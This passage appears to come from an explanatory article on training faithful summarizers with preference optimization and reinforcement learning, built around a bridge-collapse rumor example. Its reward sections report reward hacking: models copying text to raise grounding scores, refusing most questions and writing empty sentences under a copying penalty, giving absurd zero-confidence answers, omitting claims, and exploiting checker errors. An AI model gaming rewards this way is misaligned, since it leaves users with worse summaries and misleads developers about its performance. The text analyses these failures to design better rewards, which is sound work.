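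*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that training a model only against misleading cues can teach it to distrust everything in its input. It adds matched pairs in which the information is correct or irrelevant, so that training also penalizes blanket distrust.

The first two rows below form one preference pair for the thousand posts about the bridge. The other rows are more rejected answers to the same prompt. *TrueBrief* (2026) also explores this format for training small models to summarize faithfully.

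| Role | Summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | "Officials say the bridge is closed for inspection. One widely copied post says it has collapsed, but two undated pictures show it standing." | None |
| Rejected | "Officials say the bridge is closed for inspection. It has collapsed, but two undated pictures show it standing." | States the rumor as true |
| Rejected | "Officials say the bridge is closed for inspection. One widely copied post says it is intact, and two undated pictures show it standing." | Silently corrects the rumor |
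| Rejected | "The bridge may be closed for inspection. It may have collapsed, but two undated pictures seem to show it standing." | Hedges everything |

A matched prompt should contain posts in which officials report that a section has fallen. The preferred answer to this prompt says so plainly, and a rejected answer treats the report as an unconfirmed rumor. Without this second prompt, the model could do well in training by doubting every report of a collapse.

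The answers in the table have similar lengths and share most of their words for a reason. Direct preference optimization, the method that Zahraei and colleagues studied, minimizes

−log *σ*(*β* × [log(*p*(preferred)/*p*₀(preferred)) − log(*p*(rejected)/*p*₀(rejected))]).

Here *p* is the probability the model now gives an answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this training, *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The result depends only on how the two answers compare. If the preferred answers contain "may" more often, the model can improve its score by writing "may" everywhere.

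After training on pairs of answers ranked by a language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, used "appears to" 2.1 times as often and "seems to" 4.1 times as often, according to *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Training on human rankings may reduce hedging instead. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which human preference data penalized expressions of uncertainty, though they caution that nobody has shown this is the cause of certainty distortion. A developer should count hedges in the preferred and rejected answers before training on them.

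### Rewards and how models game them

In reinforcement learning, the natural reward for a faithful summary is the share of its sentences that a checker finds supported by the sources. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, showed that models can raise this score by copying. Let *ρ* be the share of copied sentences, *s*_c the share of those that the checker supports, and *s*_a the same share for sentences the model wrote itself. The reward is then

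*R* = *s*_a + *ρ*(*s*_c − *s*_a).

In one dataset, people judged 1.9 percent of copied sentences unsupported, compared with 12.2 percent of the others. At those rates, a model could raise its score from 87.8 to 98.1 percent by copying every sentence instead of none, without writing any better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with this score as the reward, then tried two common defenses.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
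|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| Reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

Each defense stopped one trick, but the model then learned another. When penalized for copying, it refused to answer most questions and filled many of its answers with sentences that added no information beyond what was in the question.

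Pham and colleagues had more success by scoring sentences one at a time. They gave a sentence credit only if the model wrote most of it, it added something beyond the question, and the sources supported it. Training then compared it with every other sentence the model produced for that question, so a bad sentence couldn't benefit from the good ones around it. Across four models and five datasets, this lowered the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38 percent and increased the number of supported ones by 46 percent. People who checked one model's answers found 24.8 percent of sentences unsupported, down from 33.2 percent. The models had at most nine billion parameters, and they refused less often even when the sources held no answer.

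This reward would still fail in the bridge example. The copying test detects only matching runs of at least five words, and "The bridge has collapsed" has four. Hundreds of posts support the sentence, so it would probably get full credit. The checker should instead compare each sentence with the list of sources, where the entry reads "an anonymous user says the bridge has collapsed". That entry supports "One user says the bridge has collapsed" but not "The bridge has collapsed". Short quotations that name their speaker should still get credit, because quoting a post is a good way to report it.

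Rewarding a summary for matching how the story turned out would be worse. It would favor lucky guesses, as in testing, and a model that guessed "no collapse" might rewrite the rumor to match its guess. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) found a similar problem in medical questions. Training only for correct answers improved correctness but reduced the score for factual support by 0.43, to 2.82. Adding a reward for faithfulness raised that score to 4.55 with little effect on correctness.

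Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, offer a reward that suits crowd summaries better. In their early experiments, models rewarded for short correct answers learned to copy bits of text and lost the ability to write full answers. So the researchers also had the model write a long answer, and rewarded it if the model could still answer the question when the long answer replaced the source text. With this and two other rewards, Llama-3 8B's overall score on 11 tasks rose by 22.6 percent.

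In the bridge example, a separate model could read only the summary and answer questions such as "How many independent sources report a collapse?" and "Has anyone confirmed it?" The summarizer's reward would depend on whether those answers matched the labels. A summary that repeated the rumor as fact would fail, and so would one that hedged about the closure. A model could still score well with a badly written list of facts that answers the expected questions, so the questions should vary and people should read some of the summaries.

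A badly designed reward for stated confidence can encourage wrong answers, as Tan, Lin and Motani (2026) point out in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Suppose the reward is 1 − (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and states 60 percent confidence earns 0.76 on average. If it deliberately gives an absurd answer with zero confidence, it earns 1. Adding *y* to the reward fixes this, because the honest answer then earns 1.36 on average and the absurd one still earns 1.

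Heavy penalties for misreporting claims can train a model to leave them out. Suppose a correctly reported claim earns 1 point and an unmarked assertion or silent correction loses 24, in line with the earlier estimate of the harm. If the model makes such an error with probability *q*, reporting a claim earns 1 − 25*q* points on average, so the model scores better by omitting the claim when its error rate is above 4 percent. If omitting a claim loses 2 points, reporting scores better up to an error rate of 12 percent. The penalty for omission should apply only to claims that belong in the summary, so that the model has no reason to repeat an accusation against the engineer. Training should also penalize needless hedges, or the model will hedge whatever it can't omit.

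Even a good reward has no effect if the model never produces the behavior being rewarded. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that training can move a model toward its input or toward its prior beliefs, whichever earns the reward, as long as the model produces the rewarded behavior often enough. A model that never writes "One widely copied post says" should therefore train on supervised examples before reinforcement learning. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) uses this order to train models that summarize conversations among several speakers.

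Developers also need to watch for tricks that the reward fails to penalize. *LoVeC* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to teach models to state their confidence in long answers, tracked the answers' length, accuracy and variety and found no sign of gaming. For crowd summaries, developers could similarly track copied text, hedges, omissions and the number of named sources. A judge not used in training should do the final grading, as in the experiments by Pham and colleagues, because a model may have learned to exploit the mistakes of the checker that trained it.
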